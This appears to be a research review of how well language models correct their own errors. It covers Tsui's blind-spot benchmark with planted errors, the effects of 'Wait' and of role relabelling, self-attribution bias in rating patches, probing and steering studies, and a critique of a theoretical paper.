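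The break-even rule is hard to satisfy for models this accurate. GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of the *TrussTutor-Bench* problems when it worked on them itself, and it failed to confirm the students' work 3.5% of the time. If it also abandoned 3.5% of its own right answers when challenged, 0.97 × 0.035, or 3.4%, of all its answers would change from right to wrong. Only 3% were wrong initially, so it would lose accuracy even if it corrected all of them.

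## The same error under the model's name and under the user's

Experiments that ask a model to review its own answers can't fully separate errors it can't fix from errors it could fix but doesn't, because its errors are mostly on questions it finds hard. Tsui instead uses errors that the model can often fix, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and puts the same error once in the user's message and once at the start of the model's own reply. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't be the reason, because the question, the error and the weights are the same in both cases.

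Tsui's benchmark applies this design to 2,047 errors. The experimenter must be able to write the first part of a model's reply and leave off the marker that would end it, so the main comparison uses 14 openly released models, none of them in reasoning mode.

### Three sets of planted errors

The easiest set, SCLI5 (for "Self-correct Like I am 5"), has 286 questions such as what 3 − 1 is, which letter comes before C, or which of two numbers is larger. A program supplied the wrong answers, and most of them are off by one or are the wrong one of two options. There is no reasoning to follow, so a model only has to notice the error and correct it.

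GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school maths problems. Tsui used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to insert one mistake (a misreading of the question, a bad plan or an arithmetic error) into a correct solution to each problem. Tsui then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to confirm that the faulty reasoning led to the wrong answer, and dropped six problems where it didn't.

The 448 problems in PRM800K-SC come from a collection of competition maths problems. Their wrong solutions are the most realistic of the three sets, because a version of GPT-4 produced them while trying to solve the problems. However, the errors come from a different model than the one being tested.

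Each model could write up to 1,024 tokens, and Gemini compared each final answer with the correct one. On the two sets with reasoning, the planted text stopped before the final answer, so the model could still correct the error before answering. Neither version of the prompt asked the model to check anything. Tsui left such a request out of the user's message to keep the two versions as similar as possible.

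### The blind spot rate

Tsui defines the blind spot rate as

blind spot rate = 1 − (accuracy on own-role errors / accuracy on user-role errors)

In one experiment, a model repaired 55.6% of the errors in the user's message and 36.3% of the same errors in its own reply. This gives a rate of 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, meaning that the model repaired about a third fewer errors when they were in its own reply. The rate is 0 if the error's position makes no difference, 1 if the model never repairs errors in its own reply, and negative if it repairs more of them there than in the user's message.

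These are the average accuracies of the 14 models, including their results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply:

| Error set | In the model's reply | In the user's message | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 (simple questions) | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC (grade-school maths) | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC (competition maths) | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

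The formula gives blind spot rates of 45%, 79% and 68% for these averages. Tsui reports an overall average of 64.5%. The gap grew much larger when the planted text continued to a final answer.

The blind spot rate measures what share of a model's correction ability goes unused, not how large that ability is. On the competition problems, DeepSeek-V3 repaired 47.5% of the errors in its own reply and 77.5% of those in the user's message, for a blind spot rate of 39%. Llama-3.3-70B has a lower rate, 31%, but it repaired only 24.6% and 35.9%. Someone who chose the model with the lower rate would get the one that repaired about half as many of the errors in its own replies.

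Models also differ enormously. Llama 4 Scout repaired 97.6% of the simple errors in its own replies, so generating text one token at a time does not make the blind spot unavoidable. Qwen3-14B repaired only one of the 286 simple errors but 25.4% of the errors on the competition problems, so it presumably knows the answers to simple questions such as which letter comes after A.

Tsui repeated the tests with some randomness in the choice of tokens and reran the competition problems with a longer limit of 4,096 tokens. The gap remained in both cases. The longer limit hardly changed most models' results, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 93.8% on errors in the user's message and from 47.5% to 50.9% on errors in its own reply. Because the first gain was larger, its blind spot rate grew to 46%.

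### What moves along with the role

Moving an error from the model's reply to the user's message changes both the chat role and the model's position in the turn. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new turn and has to write something. When the error is in its own reply, the model is partway through a turn that may already look finished. After "The answer is 3", for example, it is very likely to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes role and position together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

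For some models, a good part of the result seems to come from the model writing nothing further. Tsui counted empty continuations as failures to correct, and they were common in Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small. They would also help explain why a model can do worse on the simple questions than on competition maths, since the simple answers are complete sentences and the faulty solutions still need an ending. On this view, the model has often stopped before any sign of a judgement could appear, rather than judged the wrong answer to be right.

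The user version may get more corrections partly because it looks like a request to check the answer. People who send a chatbot a question together with an answer usually want to know whether the answer is right, even if they don't ask. The same words at the start of the model's own reply don't imply that request.

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, found a similar gap when it tested 12 models on 968 dialogues with planted errors. The models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. They also did worse when the dialogue was supposed to be their own than when they were criticising someone else's. This supports the general pattern, but users and assistants make different kinds of mistakes with tools, so comparing user errors with assistant errors doesn't hold the error fixed as Tsui's comparison does.

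### What "Wait" shows

Adding "Wait" cut the average blind spot rate by 89.3% and raised the models' average accuracy by 156%, even though the error stayed in the model's reply, in the same turn. Some models did better this way than when the error was in the user's message. Having the error in its own reply therefore doesn't prevent a model from correcting it, and the models could usually do so once something prompted them to start.

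"Wait" has at least two effects. It stops the model from ending its turn at that point, and it suggests that something is wrong. Tsui also tried "But" and "However", which keep the turn open too. On the grade-school problems, "But" raised accuracy from 18.3% to 61.1% and "However" raised it to 60.2%, compared with 79.6% for "Wait". The choice of word clearly matters, though the other two still produced most of the gain seen with "Wait". Since all three words hint at a change of direction, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came just from continuing to write. A neutral opening such as "So" would test that better.

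"Wait" also gives the model some information, because the experimenter adds it knowing that the text contains an error. Huang and colleagues similarly used the answer key to choose which answers their models should reconsider. A developer can't do this in a product without already knowing which answers are wrong, and adding "Wait" to every answer would risk changing right ones. Every item in the three sets contains an error, so the accuracies in the table show how often the model corrects errors but not how often it would abandon a right answer.

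So the results with "Wait" are good evidence of a latent ability to repair planted errors but weaker evidence of a latent ability to notice them unprompted.

### Reasoning modes and training examples

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui compared six ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts, averaging accuracy over the three sets of errors in the model's own reply:

| Ordinary model | Default | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
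|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.4% | 70.7% (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1% | 88.4% | 84.3% (same model, reasoning on) |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6% | 79.1% | 89.4% (same model, reasoning on) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.2% | 86.9% | 84.5% (same model, reasoning on) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 33.5% | 86.5% | 87.6% (same model, reasoning on) |

In five of the six cases, adding one word brought the ordinary model to within about four points of its reasoning counterpart, or above it. The Qwen3 rows are the most informative because all three columns use the same weights and only the conversation format changes. Qwen3-32B repaired 4.6% of the errors with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. The ability must already be in the weights, and whoever chooses the setting affects how often the model uses it. But developers have many reasons to turn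 reasoning off, including cost and speed, so the setting isn't evidence that they want to prevent corrections.

The reasoning models often opened their repairs with the kind of word Tsui had added by hand. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, began 72.5% of its repairs of grade-school problems with "Wait", and Phi-4-reasoning-plus began 86.1% of its repairs of simple questions the same way. Ordinary models produced 179.5% more of these correction markers on the grade-school problems, and 73.6% more on the competition problems, when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own reply.

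Tsui suspected that the models had seen few such words in post-training and counted them in eight public datasets. The markers were "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Hang on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" at the start of a sentence. In five datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, only about 5% to 10% of the answers contained any markers. One of these five, OpenAssistant, contains only text written by people. In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the median answer contained 30 markers in one and 170 in the other. The median was zero in a third, s1K-1.1, which has only 1,000 examples.

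These counts fit the idea that models rarely correct themselves because their training data contains few examples of it, but they are a rough measure. Many sentences that start with "However" don't correct anything, and the answers in reasoning datasets are long, so any word is likely to appear more often in them. The public datasets are also only a proxy for the data the makers of the 14 models used.

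Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, is a more direct test. Tsui fine-tuned a model on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot rate fell by 76.0%. The largest of the instruction datasets has 7.4 million examples, so training on so few probably brought out an ability the model already had. It could also have taught the model something new, so the result with "Wait" is better evidence of a latent ability. A fall in the rate is hard to interpret alone, because the rate falls if a model gets better at correcting errors presented as its own or worse at correcting errors presented as the user's.

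None of this explains why text in the model's own turn should get less scrutiny. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) discusses Tsui's figures and notes that earlier work doesn't formally explain why generating a token should make a model less able to detect an error in it. Tsui also looked for a direction in the models' internal states that corresponds to conversational role, and used it for steering. Such a direction offers a way to change the role inside the network without changing the words or their position, which comparing prompts can't do.

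### Naming the error or silently getting it right

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, moved errors between roles in a setting closer to how companies use models as agents. An agent works through a task in steps and keeps notes on its reasoning. Chen and colleagues added a wrong claim to these notes, such as 5 × 16 = 96, let the agent continue for two turns, and kept only the tasks where it did not point out the error.

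They then asked the agent to audit its reasoning, name any wrong intermediate result and correct it. In the baseline condition, the agent received only this request. In the other conditions, it first received a second copy of the wrong claim, which appeared as a user's message, a user's message starting with "Wait", a calculator's output or an entry in a system block tagged "memory". The wording of the claim and the request never changed. Because the agent always started a new turn after the request, this design avoids a problem in Tsui's, where the models could stop instead of continuing.

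Chen and colleagues tested nine models on three kinds of task: arithmetic, newly generated puzzles about the order of five things, and multiple-choice logic questions. They ran 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 items in each. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the nine models, judged whether each reply, including its own, explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The most effective label raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of the 12 combinations, and nine of those increases remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The increases in the other two combinations were not statistically significant.

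Picking the best of four labels after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the effect. But the memory label alone increased explicit correction in all 12 combinations, by an average of 49 points, and the increase was significant in the same ten. The choice of label mattered a lot for some models. For Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, the memory label added 87 points and the calculator label only 3. Both labels present the claim as coming from outside the model's reasoning, so whether the claim is presented as the model's own can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that a label works best when the claim is something one would expect to find under it.

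For the two largest open models, they also checked whether the final answers to the arithmetic problems were right:

| Where the second copy appeared | Qwen2.5-72B: named the error | Qwen2.5-72B: right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B: named the error | Llama-3.3-70B: right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| User's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
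| Calculator output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| System block tagged "memory" | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Without any relabelling, Llama never named the error but still gave the right answer 70% of the time, by working the problem out again and leaving the wrong claim in its notes. The memory label made it name the error in 26 of 30 cases, but its final answers were, if anything, worse. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant, though a test with 30 items could miss fairly large effects. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's 13-point drop runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7.

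So relabelling led the models to name errors but didn't detectably improve their answers. The large gains are therefore limited evidence about self-correction. The models could often produce a correct answer already, and the ability they weren't using was mainly the ability to name the error. Naming it is still useful, because otherwise a person reading the agent's notes would find a wrong figure followed by a right answer, and another program might use the wrong figure.

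Tsui scored final answers and found large differences between the two roles. The results here may differ because every agent in this comparison was asked to check for errors, while Tsui's models were not. That request may have been enough to get the right answer in most cases, so that the labels could improve only the naming of the error.

A separate experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this reading. They took problems that the models had solved correctly and planted a wrong claim in one place, using a neutral prompt. When the claim was in Qwen2.5-72B's own notes, the model adopted the error in its final answer 83.3% of the time. When the same claim came from a user, a tool or the memory block, this happened at most 3.3% of the time, no more often than with no planted claim. As in Tsui's tests, the source of the claim had a very large effect on the answer itself. But an instruction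 to treat the memory as true without checking it was enough to raise the adoption rate from 3.3% to 70%.

### Whether the second copy gives the error away

In the relabelling experiment, the agent's notes contain several intermediate results, but the experimenters repeat only the wrong one, just before the agent looks for mistakes. This may tell the agent where to look. Noticing and locating errors is the hard part of self-correction, so such a hint could account for the whole effect.

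Chen and colleagues tested this on the arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-72B by changing how the second copy appeared:

| Form of the second copy | Named the error |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| Another entry in the agent's own notes | 23.3% |
| In square brackets, with no role label | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE", with no role label | 36.7% |
| Inside a meaningless tag, with no role label | 40.0% |
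| In a system block with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| In a system block tagged "note" | 50.0% |
| In a system block tagged "context" | 53.3% |
| In a system block tagged "retrieved" | 63.3% |
| In a system block tagged "memory" | 70.0% |

Repetition alone explains little of the 53.3 points that the memory block added. A second copy of the claim in the agent's own notes, in the same position as the memory entry, added 6.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Separating the claim from the surrounding text explains more, since a meaningless tag with no role label added 23.3 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points to the role label.

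The paper's own test of different tags casts doubt on its headline explanation that the chat role is responsible. The system block with a nonsense tag has the same role as the memory block, but the model named the error in only 30% of cases, no more than with the plain wrappers. The word "memory", or a similar word such as "retrieved", made the difference. So for this model, the system role alone seems to add nothing, and the gain seems to come from setting the claim apart and describing it as stored information. This is still evidence of a latent ability, because the framing changed while the weights and the claim stayed the same.

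Asking the agent to be more suspicious did not have the same effect. Qwen2.5-72B named the error in 3.3% of cases when warned that earlier thoughts might contain errors, and in none when warned about the arithmetic. It did so in 23.3% of cases when told to restate its intermediate results and then verify them. Under all three prompts, the model tended to recompute the answer without mentioning the mistake. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models lack "addressability", the ability to treat a claim in their own reasoning as a separate thing they can reject. They suggest that post-training gives models far more practice at responding to messages from others than to their own notes.

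They also argue that the role matters more than the word "Wait", because a user's message without it usually worked at least as well as one with it. This comparison doesn't bear directly on Tsui's result, because Tsui added the word to the model's own text, where it begins a correction in the model's voice rather than being part of what a user wrote.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues tried five wordings of the audit request, and the gain from the memory label ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points, with an average of 31. The main experiment used the wording with the largest gain. The smallest gain came from a request to point out any wrong value "by name", which by itself doubled the baseline rate. The baseline rate was also 16.7% in the main experiment but 30.0% in a later batch with the same tasks and settings.

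A more serious problem is that every repeated claim was wrong. An agent that tends to object to any claim in a memory block just before an audit would score well on this test but also reject correct claims. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this and call it the natural next experiment. Until someone runs it, the explicit correction rate has the same weakness as the results with "Wait", because neither accounts for false alarms.

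The effect was smaller or absent in models that already named their errors. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 82.4% of cases with no relabelling, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so in all of its 57 trials under every condition. Even with reasoning on, Qwen3-30B started at 53.3% and gained 30 points from the memory label. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the pattern suggests the problem may be smaller in newer ones.

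### Planted errors and a model's own

Most of this evidence comes from planted mistakes that the tested model did not make. Planting them makes the comparison fair, because every model gets the same errors in both positions. But an error that a model would never make is likely to stand out more than its own errors, which were plausible enough for it to write.

Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves. When these errors were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, compared with averages of 62% to 91% for errors planted in the user's message. Attributing a model's own errors to the user therefore did little to help it find them. The models seem to have been unable to notice most of these errors, at least without being asked to look.

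This greatly limits how much the blind spot can matter in practice. If the user's message brings out roughly all the ability a model has, removing the blind spot would fix at most about 11 of every 100 errors. Even then, accuracy could fall, because a model that reconsiders its answers may also spoil some that were right. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and repairs 10.8% of its errors when it reconsiders. By the break-even rule, reconsidering improves its accuracy only if it spoils fewer than 0.6% of its right answers (0.05 × 0.108 / 0.95 ≈ 0.006). Few of the models in the review experiments came close to a rate that low.

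Results from programming are more encouraging. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for software problems and then rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They used the software's tests to determine which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated the patch in the same reply that produced it, and to 92% when it did so on the next turn. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for patches that failed.

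Here the errors were the model's own, and it recognised them much better when they appeared under the user's name. This is probably the best evidence that a model's position in the conversation can suppress its ability to notice its own mistakes. The suppression was only partial, since 89% is still far better than chance. Rating a patch is easier than fixing it. GPT-5 was also asked for a rating, while Tsui's benchmark gave no instruction to check. These differences may explain why GPT-5 recognised so many of its failures and Tsui's models so few.

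Planted text gave a different result. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches equally well, at 99%, whether they appeared in the user's message or as its own earlier work. Telling a model that it had written something also made little difference. The bias seems to depend on whether the model really generated the text, perhaps because it somehow recognises its own output. Tsui found a large gap with planted errors, but those models had to decide for themselves whether to check. Asking directly for a rating may remove that part of the problem and leave a smaller bias that appears only with a model's own work.

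*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a new conversation, because the work then arrives as outside input, which should remove the trigger for the blind spot. The paper presents this explanation as a hypothesis and does not measure the blind spot directly. The GPT-5 ratings suggest that this kind of review can help with code, but Tsui's results on models' own errors suggest that a change of speaker alone often won't be enough.

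Tests with planted errors can therefore overstate how well models notice their own mistakes. They can also miss a bias that arises only when a model judges something it has just written.

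## What inside the network precedes a correction

GPT-5's ratings of its own patches show that position in a conversation can affect how well a model judges its work, but they don't show what happens inside the model. When a model leaves an error in place, its internal state might still differ from the state that follows a right answer. This would support the claim, because the model would be detecting errors without reporting them. If the two states look the same, there would be nothing to suppress. Researchers can check this in openly released models.

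### Reading and changing the internal state

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists. They collect hidden states from examples with known labels, such as right and wrong answers, and fit weights w and a constant b in

p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. They then test the probe on new examples. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on three-digit additions. From the hidden states, the probes recovered both the sum the model gave and the correct sum, even when the two differed. Error detectors built on this work predicted whether the model was right with over 90% accuracy.

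A probe shows that the hidden state contains some information, but the model may never use it. To test whether the hidden state affects the output, researchers change the state and observe what happens. In activation steering, they replace the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is often a difference between two averages, like the vector Lee used, and α sets the strength. In patching, they copy a hidden state from one run into another. If steering along v changes the output more than a random vector does, that direction can influence the behaviour. However, a large α may produce behaviour the network would rarely show without steering.

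### Taking back a wrong answer

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied retraction, in which a model gives an answer and immediately says, unprompted, that the answer is wrong. The model doesn't have to supply the right answer. The study left out reasoning models, which retract often.

Yang and Jia wanted errors that each model had the information to recognise, so they built a separate test set for each model. Some questions asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. Others asked for a child of a celebrity's parent. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton" to the politician question, they asked it separately where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions contradicted it. They added right answers for comparison, put each answer back in the model's turn, and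 let the model continue.

On the birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, OLMo-2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. On the celebrity questions, the rates were 15%, 1.5% and 3% respectively. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions. These rates cover only errors that the models had the facts to recognise, so the rates for all errors would probably be lower.

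Yang and Jia then trained a probe on 2,400 unrelated trivia and science questions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. The probe's output, which they call the model's belief, measures only whether the hidden state after an answer resembles the states that follow right answers in the training set. On the new test sets, the probe was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Three measures of the model's uncertainty predicted retraction hardly better than chance.

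This counts against a simple version of the claim. If the models had detected their errors without retracting them, the probe should have marked those errors as wrong, but it mostly classified them as correct. Llama could produce Clinton's birthplace in response to a separate question, so its weights contained the fact, but it apparently didn't use that fact to assess its original answer. There was little sign that it had already detected the mistake, though the probe might have missed this because it was trained on errors that another model wrote.

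Steering showed that the belief direction can cause retraction. Yang and Jia changed the hidden state only at the last token of the answer. Pushing it towards "incorrect" made the models retract over 70% of all answers, and pushing it towards "correct" reduced retractions to almost none. For Llama-3.1-8B on the birthplace questions, they also tried adding the word "is" after the answer, which stops the model from ending its reply there:

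| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 26% | 3% |
| "is" added | 57% | 12% |
| "is" added, steered towards "incorrect" | 97% | 96% |
| "is" added, steered towards "correct" | 32% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned to judge its answers | 85% | 24% |

The last column follows from the precision Yang and Jia report, since about half the answers in the set were right. Steering towards "incorrect" made the model retract nearly every answer. The direction controls whether the model retracts, but it doesn't help the model recognise when it should. Lee's steering against caving had the same problem. In maths problems, steering at the point of a mistake led Llama to the right final answer in 20% of cases, but the researchers had to find the mistake first.

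Tsui compared "Wait", "But" and "However" but not a neutral continuation, which the word "is" provides. Llama normally ended its reply immediately after 74% of its answers to the birthplace questions. Making it continue with "is" more than doubled its retractions of wrong answers, even though the word doesn't hint that anything is wrong. It made no real difference on the celebrity questions, however. Qwen almost never stopped right after its birthplace answers, yet it retracted only 11% of the wrong ones. Stopping early therefore explains some missing corrections, but only for some models and questions.

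Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to follow each answer with a statement of whether it was correct. Afterwards, the original probe's output matched the true answers more closely. The training seems to have improved the model's internal assessment as well as teaching it to add the statement.

### A verdict before anyone asks

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, offers better evidence for a dormant detector. The team had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it flagged about a third of its wrong answers and rarely flagged a right one.

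The researchers trained a probe on the hidden state at the line break just after the answer. A model processes text in order, so this state can't depend on the later request for a verdict. Yet among the wrong answers, the probe ranked errors that Gemma would flag above errors it would endorse 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the analysis. Gemma's verdict was therefore largely determined before the request. The probability that Gemma had given to the words of its answer didn't help separate the two kinds of error.

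Patching suggests that the verdict depends on this signal. When Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer's representation, Gemma's verdicts barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring only the hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Removing only that state from an intact run had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

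This signal fits the idea of a dormant detector, because a model that isn't asked for a verdict may never act on it, but the detector is weak. Gemma's second answers raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, and the probe could barely predict which changes would succeed (61%, where 50% is chance). Even when asked directly, Gemma marked two thirds of its wrong answers as correct, so many of its errors may produce no useful signal.

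Results for longer reasoning are less encouraging. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a maths solution would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe rated a wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a right one 95% of the time. It scored 79% from the first step alone, while a classifier that used only the text of that step scored 59%. But the researchers couldn't use the signal to repair the solutions. Steering the model raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Asking it to revise its solutions lowered accuracy by three points, and asking only when the solution was known to be wrong raised it by one. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

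It may not be much of an error signal either. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so a probe can score well just by recognising difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in the reasoning add little to predictions of correctness across questions after accounting for difficulty, though they still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Yuan and colleagues also find some difference between solutions to the same problem, but it helped little in practice. Choosing the attempt the probe rated best out of 12 per problem gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. A probe that could reliably recognise a bad attempt should have done much better.

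The patching test is also hard to interpret. Mixing hidden states from a correct solution into another attempt reduced the 3B model's accuracy to zero in one setting. The procedure probably damaged the model, so the test can't show whether the signal normally has any effect.

Other attempts to act on internal signals have had mixed results. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested four methods on 400 clinical cases in which models had to identify patients who needed urgent care, and found that the methods could not correct the models' errors. Sun and colleagues had more success with addition. They used their detectors to choose which reasoning steps a model should redo, which raised accuracy and disturbed few correct steps. A model that knows a sum is wrong can probably fix it by adding again, but knowing about an error helps less when the model doesn't know how to solve the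 problem.

### Recovering from an off-topic push

In steering experiments by AE Studio, a model appeared to monitor its own internal state. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B everyday questions while strengthening an unrelated feature, a direction in the hidden state that often corresponds to a recognisable topic. In one case, they asked how to calculate probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability.

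Llama restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. About half of the restarts were better than the first attempt, which gives the 3.8% success rate mentioned earlier. The four smaller models succeeded less than 1% of the time. No model restarted without steering.

The researchers then searched for features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching off 26 of them reduced restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce them. The 26 features evidently contribute to restarting, but only about half were more active during off-topic text, so they don't form a clean off-topic detector. On a separate set of questions, switching off only the features that were less active during off-topic text also reduced restarts.

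Another control shows that a model can restart just from reading off-topic text, without monitoring its hidden state. The researchers placed the off-topic openings at the start of an unsteered Llama's reply. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. Steering therefore seems to have made recovery harder.

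A model that notices a mistake by reading its own text is still self-correcting. The unsteered Llama could nearly always recover once it restarted, but it restarted only about one time in ten, even though the text was plainly off topic. This resembles Tsui's results with planted errors, which models often repaired only after something prompted them to begin.

Telling the steered Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%, and successful ones from 3.8% to 14.8%. The default rate had therefore understated what the model could do. But the instruction may not have improved the model's ability to notice drift. Most first attempts under steering were poor, so even restarting at random would often have helped. Giving the same instruction without steering would show how often it causes needless restarts.

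### Why a model's own error might look right

None of these experiments explains why an error should be harder to detect in the model's own turn. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, a July 2026 paper by Ingrid Petrova and Luan Vejsiu, proposes a mathematical explanation. It describes the hidden state as changing from one token to the next by

h_t = h_(t−1) + f(h_(t−1), earlier tokens)

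The matrix J_t maps a small disturbance in one state to the resulting disturbance in the next, and the product F = J_T … J_1 gives its effect after T tokens. The spectral radius ρ of F, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether a disturbance eventually fades when F acts on it repeatedly. The paper's main theorem is that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1.

The theorem assumes that the matrices J_t are bounded in size, that the state follows the formula above, and that F has a single largest eigenvalue. The second assumption doesn't hold for a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models. In a transformer, this kind of addition runs from layer to layer within one token. The next token starts from its own representation and draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention.

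The mathematics establishes the standard result that disturbances eventually fade under repeated action of F if ρ is below 1, and some persist or grow if it isn't. Petrova and Vejsiu only assert the link to self-correction. They argue that a growing error makes the model confident in its mistake, but a larger disturbance could just as well be easier to notice. They also argue that a user's error avoids this problem because it enters as fixed text. But in Tsui's main tests, the errors in the model's reply were fixed text too, because the experimenter had planted them.

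Under a second theorem, a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when its effect on the hidden state, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For ρ of 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word that disturbs the state would exceed it. The paper places models with a blind spot in this range, where it acknowledges that the threshold is meaningless. To reproduce Tsui's result with "Wait", it uses ρ = 0.95, but under its first theorem a model with that value has no blind spot.

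The paper estimates ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with blind spot rates of 64.2% and 61.5%, and at 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with rates of 9.8% and 7.4%. The explanation has little support so far, because any property that distinguishes ordinary models from reasoning models would fit this pattern, and because the figures are inconsistent. The paper gives an average rate of 64.5% for these four models, but their individual rates average 35.7%.

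In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent a message as their own by placing identical texts in the assistant's, user's or system's turn and comparing the hidden states. In 13 of 25 open models, the hidden states for the assistant's version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of these 13 models could recognise their own messages when asked who had written them, but none of the other 12 could. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave the answer "you" a probability of 77% for messages in its own turn and at most 7% for messages in the other turns.

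Li and colleagues then edited this mark in six of the models, going further than Tsui, who tried to find a direction for conversational role. Replacing the mark with its counterpart from a user's message almost eliminated the models' claims to have written the text. Adding the mark to a user's message made the models claim to have written that message more often, though the effect varied widely in size. The edits hardly affected the models' answers to simple multiplication problems or questions about the message's content.

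Some models have an internal label for their own turn, and this label could affect how closely they check the text in that turn. The experiments didn't test error correction, but a follow-up could remove the label from a planted error and measure whether the model corrects it more often. It could also test whether the 12 models without the label have a blind spot. If they do, the label can't be the general cause. The label also can't explain why GPT-5 overrated patches it had actually written, because the label depends on whose turn the text is in, not on who wrote it.

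### Detector or habit

A model might write "Wait, that's not right" because it has detected an error, or because it has learned that such phrases often appear in answers. Habit alone should produce the phrase about equally often after right and wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions and 3% of its right ones, so its retractions weren't just a habit. Gemma's verdicts were even more selective, but it gave them only when asked.

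Training can also produce the phrase without making the correction any better. AE Studio fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of ordinary answers and invented examples of going off topic, admitting it and starting again. With more of these examples in training, the steered model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. This is consistent with restarting being a learned habit, but the result covers only one training method, and the steering continued after each restart, which may have limited the quality of the second attempt.

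*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) counted how often three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters proposed an answer before they finished reasoning. In 84% to 89% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times on average. A word such as "Wait" or "But" immediately followed at least half of the proposals before the last one. Most of this rechecking left the answer unchanged, which is consistent with habit. The count misses any errors that the models caught before they first proposed an answer.

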